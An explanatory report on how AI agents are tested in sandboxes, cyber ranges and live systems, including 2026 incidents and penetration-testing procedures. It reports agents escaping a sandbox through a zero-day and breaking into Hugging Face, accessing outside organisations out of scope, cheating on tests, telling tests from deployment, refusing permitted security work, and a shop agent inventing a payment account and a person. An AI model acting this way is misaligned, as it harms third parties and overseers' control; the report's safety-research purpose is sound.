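# Testing AI agents on live systems and in isolated sandboxes

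## What an agent test consists of and where it can run

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps on its own towards a goal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that an agent works with little or no human oversight and may create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents. People can ignore a chatbot's mistaken text, but an agent may delete a file or log in to a server before anyone notices its mistake.

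Model developers, government institutes and specialist contractors therefore test agents, ideally before release. A planned test is called an evaluation, and one attempt by one agent at one task is called a run. Much of this testing concerns hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots, moved on to self-contained security puzzles, and now also simulates attacks that take many steps across a whole network.

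Testers can run an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs in it from affecting anything outside, or on a live system, which real people or organisations are using. During 2026, agents being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted on the systems of outsiders who had not agreed to take part, and all three organisations have published accounts of what went wrong.

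### One run from prompt to score

A capture-the-flag challenge is a security exercise where the player breaks into a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Security trainers set these exercises for people, and AI testers now use them too. The documentation for AISI's *Inspect*, free software for building evaluations, includes a small worked example.

The tester first writes the task, which consists of the puzzle's files and a prompt describing the model's role as a capture-the-flag player and what a flag looks like. Inspect starts an isolated Linux machine (the environment), copies the files into it and sends the prompt to the model. The model has two tools, a command line and a Python interpreter. If its first command is to list the files in its directory, for example, Inspect runs that command on the Linux machine and returns the output as text. The model uses the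 output to choose its next command, and the loop continues until it submits a possible flag. A scorer, here a single line of code, checks whether the true flag appears in the answer. The model gets up to three attempts, and the run stops at 30 messages if it hasn't already ended. Inspect logs the whole exchange for the tester to read.

The model stays outside the sandbox. As AISI explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect also sits outside and sends in the commands the model requests. The sandbox therefore confines the agent's actions. An agent escapes if its commands reach a machine they should not have reached, even if it has not copied itself anywhere.

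The scorer in this example also gives the same mark whether an agent solves the puzzle as its designer intended or finds the flag by breaking into an unrelated company. Only the log shows the difference. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 past runs that found six in which the company's model, Claude, had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three, and neither had noticed the access.

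### What an agent could do and what it would do

A test can measure two properties of an agent, usually called *capability* and *propensity*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines capability as whether an agent can perform an action, and propensity as whether it is inclined to perform it under the conditions of its deployment. Tests of capability, or ability tests, measure the most that a model could do, while tests of propensity, or conduct tests, measure what it would do.

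*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition of ability under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Most of the case for switching off safeguards during a test follows from the condition that the system tries. Safeguards are the filters, instructions and monitors a developer adds to a model at release. If a filter blocks a hacking task, the run scores zero, and the tester doesn't learn whether the model could have done it. Anthropic runs such tests without the usual safeguards to "measure what the underlying model can do". OpenAI gives the same reason in a technical report on its own incident, and adds that the results help it decide which safeguards a model will need before release.

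Tests run with safeguards off usually leave some in place. In the runs Anthropic reviewed, the models kept their safety training but lacked the monitoring and classifiers (programs that detect and block misuse) that accompany the public versions. For some other tests, the company uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety training too. In either case, the agent has fewer restraints than the product customers will get, and its developer does not yet know what it can do. Anthropic accepts that this is safe only if the containment is adequate.

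Conduct tests need a different design because there is often no right answer to score. One question in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers the model $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average, the options pay $10, $15 and $5. Taking the certain $10 is evidence of how strongly a model avoids risk, not an error. The study fits a mathematical model to many such choices to place each system on a scale.

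For agents, testers more often act out a situation. In Petri, an auditing framework from Anthropic, one model plays an auditor that leads a target model through an invented scenario, and a judge then scores the transcript. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) identifies realism as the weak point, because the auditor has to make up a plausible environment from scratch, and contrived or inconsistent details may show the target that it is in a test. That study instead starts from the transcript of a real coding session.

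Ability and conduct are hard to separate in practice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* found that systems with similar abilities performed differently on tasks because their tendencies differed, so an ability score partly reflects conduct. The incidents of 2026 happened in ability tests, but people now read them as evidence about conduct. That evidence is weak, because AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a small number of events under very specific conditions, and the institute cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

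### Environments, from imitated tools to real users

Either kind of test can run in several environments. The table lists them roughly from most to least contained, though a staging copy with no outside connection is more contained than a cyber range with a partial one.

| Environment | What the agent's commands reach | What a mistake can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tools imitated by another model | Invented replies | Nothing outside the test, though the result may mislead |
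| Container or virtual machine with no network | One isolated computer | The tester's own host machine, if isolation fails |
| Cyber range | A simulated network built for the exercise | The tester's systems around the range |
| Range with filtered internet | The range, plus approved downloads or pages | The filtering service and whatever lies behind it |
| Staging copy of a real system | A duplicate of an organisation's software, sometimes with its data | The copied data, and any live service still connected to the copy |
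| Open internet | Any system that accepts a connection | Strangers and their accounts, software and data |
| Deployed product | The service that customers are using | Those customers, and the service itself |

In *PhGPO* (2026), a study of how to train models to plan with tools, a second model imitates the tools. Each time the agent calls a tool, this model receives the tool's description, the arguments, the user's request and the recent history, and writes a short reply like one the real tool would return. If the agent tries to delete a database, it gets a message that the deletion succeeded, but no database is deleted. The value of such a test depends on how realistic the replies are, and testers have begun to check this. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a language model that scores how likely a tool's reply is to be real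 when about half of the replies in the pool are imitations.

In a container or virtual machine, the commands actually run. A container is a walled-off part of one computer that shares the host's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, which generally makes it harder to break out of. AISI's toolkit offers virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Cutting a container's network access limits the processes inside it to what the tester has put there. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a guide for users of Inspect, warns that this doesn't affect processes outside the container, so a web-search tool that runs there still works.

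A cyber range is a simulated network of machines built for security exercises. In one range, The Last Ones, the agent has to break into an imitation of a company's network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and extract data from a protected internal database. The designers grouped the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, so an agent that gets halfway earns a partial score, whereas a simple capture-the-flag task would give it nothing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) draws on sets of five runs on this range, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* pairs this range with a smaller one, in which the agent has to carry out a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

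The usual argument for some outbound access, meaning the ability of a test environment to send traffic to other networks, is that agents often need software the tester has not installed in advance. OpenAI's research environment met this need with an internal mirror, a local store of software packages, so test machines did not have to contact public download sites. Some workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. This filtering keeps most of the internet out of the agent's reach, but the agent must still be able to communicate with the mirror and the cache, which are also programs.

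A staging copy is a duplicate of a working system that an organisation keeps for trying out changes. It contains the real software and the errors that have built up in its settings, which the designer of a range can only guess at. But the owner cannot duplicate other people or their agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when an agent will deal with other organisations' agents, the tester cannot see how those agents work and has to either simulate them, perhaps wrongly, or arrange a joint exercise in a sandbox.

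Testers don't need to simulate anything when an agent runs on the open internet. AISI connected its cyber ranges to the internet so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. A deployed product also has real users, who make requests that no tester would have thought of. Its conditions keep changing, so last month's results may no longer hold.

### Broken, never closed, or left open on purpose

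A sandbox escape, in the strict sense, is when an agent gets past a boundary that was in force. Using a connection that was already there does not count, however much damage follows. This sense is more useful than the looser one common among the press and public, who tend to say an agent "escaped" whenever it turns up somewhere unexpected. The incidents of 2026 include one clear escape and two other ways of reaching the outside.

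In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability (a software weakness unknown to its maker when it is first used) to get past the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Irregular, a contractor, ran capture-the-flag tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in an environment that should have had no internet connection. The prompt told the models that the environment was offline, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. OpenAI (2026) states in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that its model accessed a real website without a sophisticated escape or a zero-day.

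AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and some of them used it against real people and organisations. The virtual machines kept the agents separate from the institute's other systems, and AISI says no agent tried to break out of them.

All three involve an out-of-scope action, something a tested agent does to a system or person that the test was not meant to touch, but they call for different fixes. The law firm Lowenstein, writing for companies' lawyers, warns that anyone who conflates the disclosures will fix the wrong thing, which seems right. A stronger container would not have helped in Irregular's tests, because the connection was open from the start. Someone needed to check it before the first run, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed among the measures the company has since adopted. AISI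 knew that its connection was open, and its mistakes were granting access without tight limits and lacking monitoring built to watch the runs as they happened.

The reason for that decision still applies. Each connection that makes a test more like real use also gives the agent something real to damage, but removing it makes the result a poorer guide to what the agent would do outside the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from deployment, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The right balance also shifts as models improve. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. A comparable case outside computing is the April 1986 turbine test at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, which staff ran on an operating reactor.

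## Choosing between a copy and the real system

A copy limits harm, and testers can reset it and repeat the same test. But testers want to know how the agent would do on the real system, and every copy leaves something out. These omissions can make an agent look stronger or weaker than it is, so testers cannot correct a score just by assuming that the copy was too easy.

### What a copy leaves out

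The best-studied omission is active defenders, and leaving them out makes an attacking agent look stronger. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten and also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten. AISI says these networks are easier targets than real ones because nobody defends them, they lack common security tools, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The attack also begins with the agent already inside the network, so the score doesn't measure its ability to break in.

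AISI has since built harder ranges, including one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence that the model can find its own way through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that it could do so while someone was trying to stop it.

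Other tests suggest that the difference between a copy and the real system matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 51%, so evasion had barely improved. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking agent on the same networks with and without a defending AI agent, which could harden machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. On simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the attacker's share of the flags from 100% to zero. On a military-style range, the attacker took all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. The effect was smaller on a simulated company network,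 where the attacker advanced at a third of its undefended speed and took 45% fewer machines. A smaller defending model on that network noticed the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender.

These drops are large, but the defenders also hardened the machines, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a watchful opponent from the effect of a better-maintained network. The authors work for a security company and a vendor of cyber ranges, which both have a commercial interest in the subject.

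Ordinary traffic matters mostly when the network is monitored. An intruder's commands stand out on a silent network but may look like a user's normal work on a busy one. A range with monitoring but no users could therefore make an attacker look weaker than it is, and a defender look stronger. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested defending agents with and without a simulated user on each client machine, over 134 episodes in all.

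The absence of human staff in a copy can also make an attack look easier or harder than it would be on the real system. An employee may notice something odd and disconnect a machine, or may open a malicious attachment and let the attacker in. Which effect is larger probably depends on the organisation.

A copy that lacks a real system's messy settings can make an agent look weaker. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, a model chained five steps to reach other users' data. The attack cost under £150 to find. AISI's engineers could follow the path but thought routine review would probably have missed it.

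The messiness of a real system can also protect it. In the same exercise, models that only read the source code reported many flaws as serious that proved minor or impossible to exploit, sometimes because another part of the system already blocked them. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a similar result from teams that used AI to scan real public code from nine government organisations. The teams reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses, but other controls already covered some of them, so a test on code alone would have overstated what an attacker could do.

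Most exercises have a solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that each of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks has a defined path to the flag. A real network may have no way in, or none that an agent could find in the time available. A guaranteed solution makes agents look stronger and gives them a reason to keep trying. Zero Energy is a better test in this respect because nobody planted a route for the models to find.

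### Real websites against replicas

Most comparisons of copies with real systems involve web agents, which use a browser for tasks such as shopping or filling in forms. A replica of a website usually stays the same from day to day and does not block automated visitors, so agents probably perform better there than on the real site, but the published numbers are less clear than they first appear.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They ran six agents on it and had at least two people judge each attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four completed between 28% and 31%. Developers had been reporting success rates close to 90% on an older benchmark, WebVoyager.

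Both benchmarks run on live sites, so this drop doesn't measure the gap between replicas and real sites. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to WebVoyager's easy tasks and lenient grading. They wrote a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic grader also relied on the agents' final answers, which often described things that had not happened. The paper gives good evidence that a live test can mislead, but little evidence about replicas.

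*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on 153 tasks across 144 live sites, including making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Sixty-eight tasks were not solved by any model. The same models score far higher on WebArena and OSWorld, two benchmarks that run on self-hosted copies. But the tasks differ as well as the setting, since ClawBench tasks require filling in long forms correctly from a user's own documents. The scores therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from the sites being real.

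Some failures had causes other than a lack of ability. Anti-bot checks blocked some agents, and some models refused harmless requests or stopped at the final confirmation page. GPT-5.4 quit in 85 of its 153 runs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that a low score on a live site may reflect the agent's limits, the site's restrictions or both.

Scores are still low in more recent live tests. *WebFovea* (2026) lists human-verified results for WebRetriever, a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites. An agent using the Kimi K3 model succeeded on 28% of them under the benchmark's protocol for completing whole tasks.

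A clean measurement of the difference between a website and its replica would test the same agent on the same tasks in both and grade the results the same way. None of these studies did that. *WebPageBench* (2026) makes a narrower comparison that may be more informative. It uses mock websites where researchers can change one control at a time, such as replacing a pop-up calendar with a plain date field. The instructions and the condition for success stay the same, so any difference in the score comes from the control. The sites also log every action, and these logs showed that agents declared success far more often than they achieved it. However, the method can only measure the effect of features that researchers think to build, and real websites have many others.

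### The case against live tests as measurements

Live tests are hard to repeat. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier check in which 12% of a sample had expired within a year. An agent may fail a task because a shop has removed the product, and the benchmark will count that as the agent's failure.

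Suppose a model scores 40% on live websites in March and its successor scores 50% in September. The improvement could come from the model or from changes to the websites. The tester can run both models in the same week if the old one is still available, but cannot recreate the conditions of March. On Online-Mind2Web, Operator scored 61.3%, while *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 later evaluations, the best of which reached 42.3%. The agents were different and the sites may have changed, so the two figures do not show that web agents got worse.

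Checking live tasks by hand helps, but it takes time. *WebFactory* (2026) used 90 live tasks and confirmed, in the 24 hours before testing, that each was still possible. Its agent scored 53.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43.0% to 63.5%, which is too wide to detect a modest improvement. A replica needs no such daily check, and the tester can reset it for hundreds of runs.

Grading is harder on live sites because the right answer may change. Unclear success criteria also make results inconsistent, according to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026). Many benchmarks now use a language model as the judge. The judge that Xue and colleagues developed agreed with people about 85% of the time, and the one in ClawBench agreed 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the model being tested. Anti-bot checks are another difficulty, and *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that they will become more restrictive.

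Internet access creates a different threat to validity, because the agent can look up the answers. People publish working attacks on known flaws and write-ups of security exercises, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that their agents retrieved such write-ups during tests. If the test is meant to measure what someone could do with the agent, looking up a published attack is fair, since a real attacker can also search the web. But finding an attack doesn't show that the agent could have devised it, and published attacks won't help against a flaw that nobody has written about.

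Testers have tried several remedies. Xue and colleagues told their agents not to use Google, but instructions are a weak control. The Decoder reports that all five models in an AISI study of cheating tried shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) checks afterwards how the agent succeeded. A second AI agent reads the record of each run that captured a flag and rejects the run if the first agent copied a public attack or used an easier flaw than the intended one. BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research agents, replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents, which also makes the test repeatable.

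Disconnecting a sandbox from the internet does not remove what a model learned in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memory of older flaws may explain part of the difference, though the newer flaws may also be harder. Either way, testers need new tasks as well as a closed network.

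### Options in between

Several designs keep part of the real system and imitate or block the rest.

| Option | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages or traffic | Real content, identical in every run | Anything the agent might do that nobody recorded |
| Imitated tools and services | Working requests and replies, and a final state that the tester can inspect | The real service's faults and oddities |
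| Live site with the last request blocked | Logins, changing pages and anti-bot checks | Exact repetition, and whatever follows the submission |
| Staging copy | Real software, settings and often detection tools | Real users and their data |
| Test rebuilt from usage logs | Real requests and half-finished work | Real responses once the agent departs from the log |

The original Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on saved copies of pages from 137 websites, and it scores agents on whether they predict the next action a person took. Xue and colleagues object that an agent cannot explore these recorded pages and has to follow the recorded route, even if another would have worked. Recordings take few resources to use and are helpful while building an agent, but they are a poor way to find out what it would do on its own.

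Imitated services let the agent choose its own steps. Claw-Eval, a benchmark with 139 tasks, runs mock services in a sandbox and checks their state after the run. If the task was to move a meeting, the grader can check the calendar instead of relying on the agent's claim that it moved the meeting. Imitated services are much better than recordings for studying how agents behave, because an agent can do something the tester did not expect and leave evidence of it.

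ClawBench runs agents on live websites and blocks the final request. For each task, a person first completes the whole process to identify the request that would place the order or send the application. A browser extension then stops that request when an agent makes it. The extension worked in all the human reference runs, but an agent may not behave like the person did. Everything else the agent sends still reaches the website, and Zhang and colleagues do not guarantee safety beyond the request they identified for each task. They also left out tasks with several irreversible steps. The method seems reasonable for an agent filling in a form, but unsuitable for one whose task is to attack something.

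Tests on a staging copy can answer questions about detection that tests on most ranges cannot, such as whether an organisation's own alarms work. AISI's copy held no real data and was separate from the system its researchers use, but it had exactly the same defences. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

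Usage logs are most helpful for tests of conduct. In the continuation audits described earlier, the agent inherits a real user's instructions and mistakes. But once the agent does something the original agent did not, the tester has to invent the consequences. Logs can also contain private information, and removing it may make the logs less realistic.

### Choosing an environment for three questions

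A sensible rule is to identify what could change the answer, then use the least exposed environment that contains it. This rule leads to different environments for the three questions below.

A sealed machine is enough to test whether an agent can exploit a known flaw, because the answer depends on the vulnerable program and its built-in defences. The tester can install both, along with any tools the agent needs. In ExploitGym, for example, each of the 898 tasks gives the agent a program with a real flaw and an input that triggers it, and the agent has to turn that input into an attack that retrieves a flag. The agent can reset the target after a failed attempt, and the tester can switch individual defences on and off to see how much each one helps. With standard defences off and a two-hour limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Noze reports a newer figure of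 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

The flaw being tested determines how isolated the sandbox must be. In a container, an agent that learns to attack the kernel, the core of the operating system, may also be able to attack the host. ExploitGym runs its kernel tasks inside virtual machines. Putting the same program on the open internet would not make the test more informative, and could let the agent look up a published attack.

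**Can the agent take over a defended network?** The answer depends on what the defenders do, so testing on a single machine is not enough. The least exposed choice is a closed cyber range with working detection tools, simulated users and a defender that responds. Running the attack with and without the defender, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did, shows how much the defence affects the result. The tester should also record when the first alarm went off, since an agent that takes over the whole network after setting off every alarm might still fail against a competent security team.

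The range still needs no open internet connection, since a local store like OpenAI's can supply many of the tools an attacker would download. A staging copy is better for studying one company's network, because a generic range will miss that company's own mistakes. Testing the company's live network goes a step further and requires its owner's permission.

**Will the agent respect limits in ordinary office work?** This question about conduct can be tested in a mock office with email, files and a calendar, running on the tester's own machines, where the agent does tasks rebuilt from real usage logs. TheAgentCompany, a sandbox that imitates a software company, already offers 175 similar office tasks. The tester adds limits, such as a folder the agent may not open, and checks the services' records for breaches, which a score based only on task completion would miss. WebForge cites a study that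 added safety rules to WebArena, where agents completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% without breaking a rule.

In a copy such as a mock office, the tester can see that the agent sent an email it should not have sent without any real person receiving it. A copy also makes it practical to do enough runs to look for rare behaviour. If an agent breaks no limits in 300 independent runs, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate under those conditions is below 1%. Thirty clean runs, which may be all that is practical on a live system, only rule out rates above roughly 10% at the same confidence. A rate measured in the mock office applies only there, and an agent that recognises the office as a test may behave differently at work. To estimate the rate in real use, the tester will eventually need records from real use, preferably from a deployment in which the agent has few permissions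 and a person approves anything that cannot be undone.

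## Testing live systems with the owner's permission

For decades, companies have paid outsiders to break into their networks. In these penetration tests, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, using criminals' methods, and report the weaknesses they find. They learned to keep the risk tolerable long before AI agents existed, and anyone who wants to test an agent on a live system can start from the same procedure.

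### The steps of an authorised test

The written permission is usually part of a document called the rules of engagement. *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines these as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before the test. The rules give the testers authority to carry out defined activities without asking again each time. Someone with authority over the systems has to sign the document. A manager who wants the test may not have that authority, and a company that rents its servers may also need the hosting provider's agreement.

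The parties then list the systems that the testers may attack and those they must leave alone. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a practitioners' guide, warns that testers who neglect this stage risk a test whose scope keeps growing, unsatisfied customers and legal trouble. The list needs care because a system on it may exchange data with a supplier or payment company that never agreed to the test.

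NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* suggests using some techniques only during off-hours to limit disruption to work. It advises against using a technique on a production system if it is likely to knock out a service, and recommends false data where a test could expose personal records. But the guide acknowledges that testing only a copy of the system can miss weaknesses. The testers have to tell security officers, administrators and users about the test. The testers and the system's owner each name a person who can halt the test, and agree on how to do so. The owner's staff need someone to call if they can't tell whether an alarm comes from the test or a real intruder.

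After the test, the testers remove the accounts and software they added and hand over or destroy any data they copied. The owner fixes the weaknesses, and the testers may come back to check the repairs.

### Which steps an agent strains

This procedure assumes a tester who understands the agreement and can be held responsible for breaking it. An agent can read the agreement but cannot be a party to it, and the people who signed may not be able to predict what the agent will do. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) argues that the gap between what an agent is allowed to do and what it is able to do widens with each more capable generation of models. An agreement that was reasonable for last year's agent may therefore be too broad for this year's.

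When an AI agent does the testing, the list of permitted systems is probably the hardest part of the owner's permission to enforce. Human testers who find an interesting server can check who owns it, and they risk their careers if they guess wrong. An agent often has the list only as text in its prompt. In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, dos Santos (2026) points out that such an agent may follow a redirect to another organisation's site, and that the operator may learn of it only from the final report. The paper proposes enforcing the limits in the software that connects the model to its tools, so that any request the model makes to an unlisted system fails.

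That software needs testing too. Dos Santos tested the author's own tool, NeuroSploit, which reads a signed digital permit listing the allowed targets. The tool rejected altered permits, flagged an expired one, and dropped an unlisted machine from its list of targets. But when the run's main target was outside the permit, the tool scanned it anyway and logged the start of the run as allowed. The tool had passed all 312 of its automated unit tests. The paper covers one tool, but it shows why a tester should try to break a tool's limits before using it on a live network.

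Tests are harder to stop in time when agents run them, because agents work quickly and can do several things at once. Cleaning up afterward requires knowing everything the agent changed, and the agent's own summary may be wrong. Dos Santos recommends a log in which each record includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that editing or removing a record causes a mismatch. Someone could still rewrite the whole log, so an outside party should keep periodic copies of the latest fingerprint.

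The final report is also less reliable. In a sandbox, capturing a flag proves that an attack worked, but the owner's network contains no flags. An agent can write a convincing account of a weakness that does not exist, and the owner's staff then waste time looking for it.

CREST, an industry body that sets standards for security firms, lists new requirements on its *AI Hub* for using AI in penetration tests in a controlled, authorised and supervised way. Fully autonomous testing still seems uncommon. In CREST's research, 47% of organisations used AI to write reports, but only 9% reported using autonomous agents for testing.

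### Agents and professionals on a university network

The most detailed public example, from December 2025, is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten security professionals and several AI agents tested a university's computer science networks. Gray Swan, one of the organisations involved, identifies the university as Stanford in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*.

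The scope covered 12 subnets, or sections of the network, with about 8,000 machines. Seven subnets were open to the public internet, and five were reachable only through a private connection. Every participant had an account with a student's permissions. The university's vulnerability disclosure policy protected people who followed its rules when looking for flaws, and it banned destructive actions. Participants could restart a service if necessary, but they had to ask before doing anything more likely to do harm than good.

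The researchers treated any system not on the list as out of scope, including those of suppliers and cloud providers. They also ruled out phishing, locking people out of their accounts and anything that could corrupt data or cause an outage. A member of the research team watched each agent's session in real time, while a member of the university's IT department watched the network. The session watchers were computer science students with security experience, whom the IT department had trained. The team could stop an agent in three independent ways: by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting the machine's network connection. The students saw no out-of-scope or unsafe activity.

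The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor model that assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight at a time in this study. A separate module tries to reproduce each weakness before ARTEMIS reports it. The team ran two versions, one with only OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The score in the table increases with both the severity of a weakness and the skill needed to find and exploit it.

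| Participant | Weaknesses reported | Share valid | Score | Model charges per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | None |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, an OpenAI agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | Not given |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | None |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid findings. The GPT-5 version came seventh, ahead of half the professionals. Most of the other agents did badly. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled early, so all three found nothing. ARTEMIS used some of the same models as the agents that refused, which suggests that whether a model refuses depends heavily on the software and instructions around it.

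Together, the professionals found 49 different weaknesses, and each found at least one that was critical. Eight of the ten submitted nothing invalid. The agents raised many more false alarms. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would probably not have made that mistake. ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces, and missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found. But it broke into an older server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open its page.

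The version of the agent that came second in the study cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The well-known figure of $18 an hour is for a different version. Both agent figures cover only the charges for using the models. They leave out the cost of the person who watched each session, whom a tester can't safely do without on a live network.

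Lin and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Participants had up to ten hours of active work, while a commercial test usually lasts one or two weeks, and the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. More importantly, the IT department knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can find weaknesses in a large, untidy, real network, but weak evidence about whether they could do so unnoticed. The models are also more than a year old, and the ranking may be quite different with current ones.

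### Later trials on working networks

In 2026 the security company Sophos ran a similar trial on itself. In *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here’s what it found*, McKerchar describes how Sophos staff gave OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to one of the company's older production networks. They chose a network separate from most of the company's critical work and easier to monitor than its cloud systems. Strict controls limited the traffic in and out, and the agent had to ask a person for approval at certain points. The team spent most of its time building these limits.

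The agent stayed within them and produced 23 findings that the company considered useful. It cut one phase of the work from three days to three hours. When one line of attack stalled, the agent proposed renting an extra cloud machine and went ahead only after a person agreed. This is the company's own account, with no human comparison group or count of false alarms, so it is better evidence about how to supervise an agent than about how good the agent was.

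Governments have run tests too, but have published much less about them. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story from June 2026, reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly secure government systems. An unnamed official said that the model identified weaknesses within hours, but not necessarily that it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had earlier said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither makes clear whether the model worked on live systems or copies.

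### A shop with real customers

Some live tests involve no hacking. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the company's chat system. Only part of the set-up was live, since the agent's email tool could not send real messages and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

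Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. On March 31, 2025, it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie, and when staff objected it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic could not explain what had caused this behavior.

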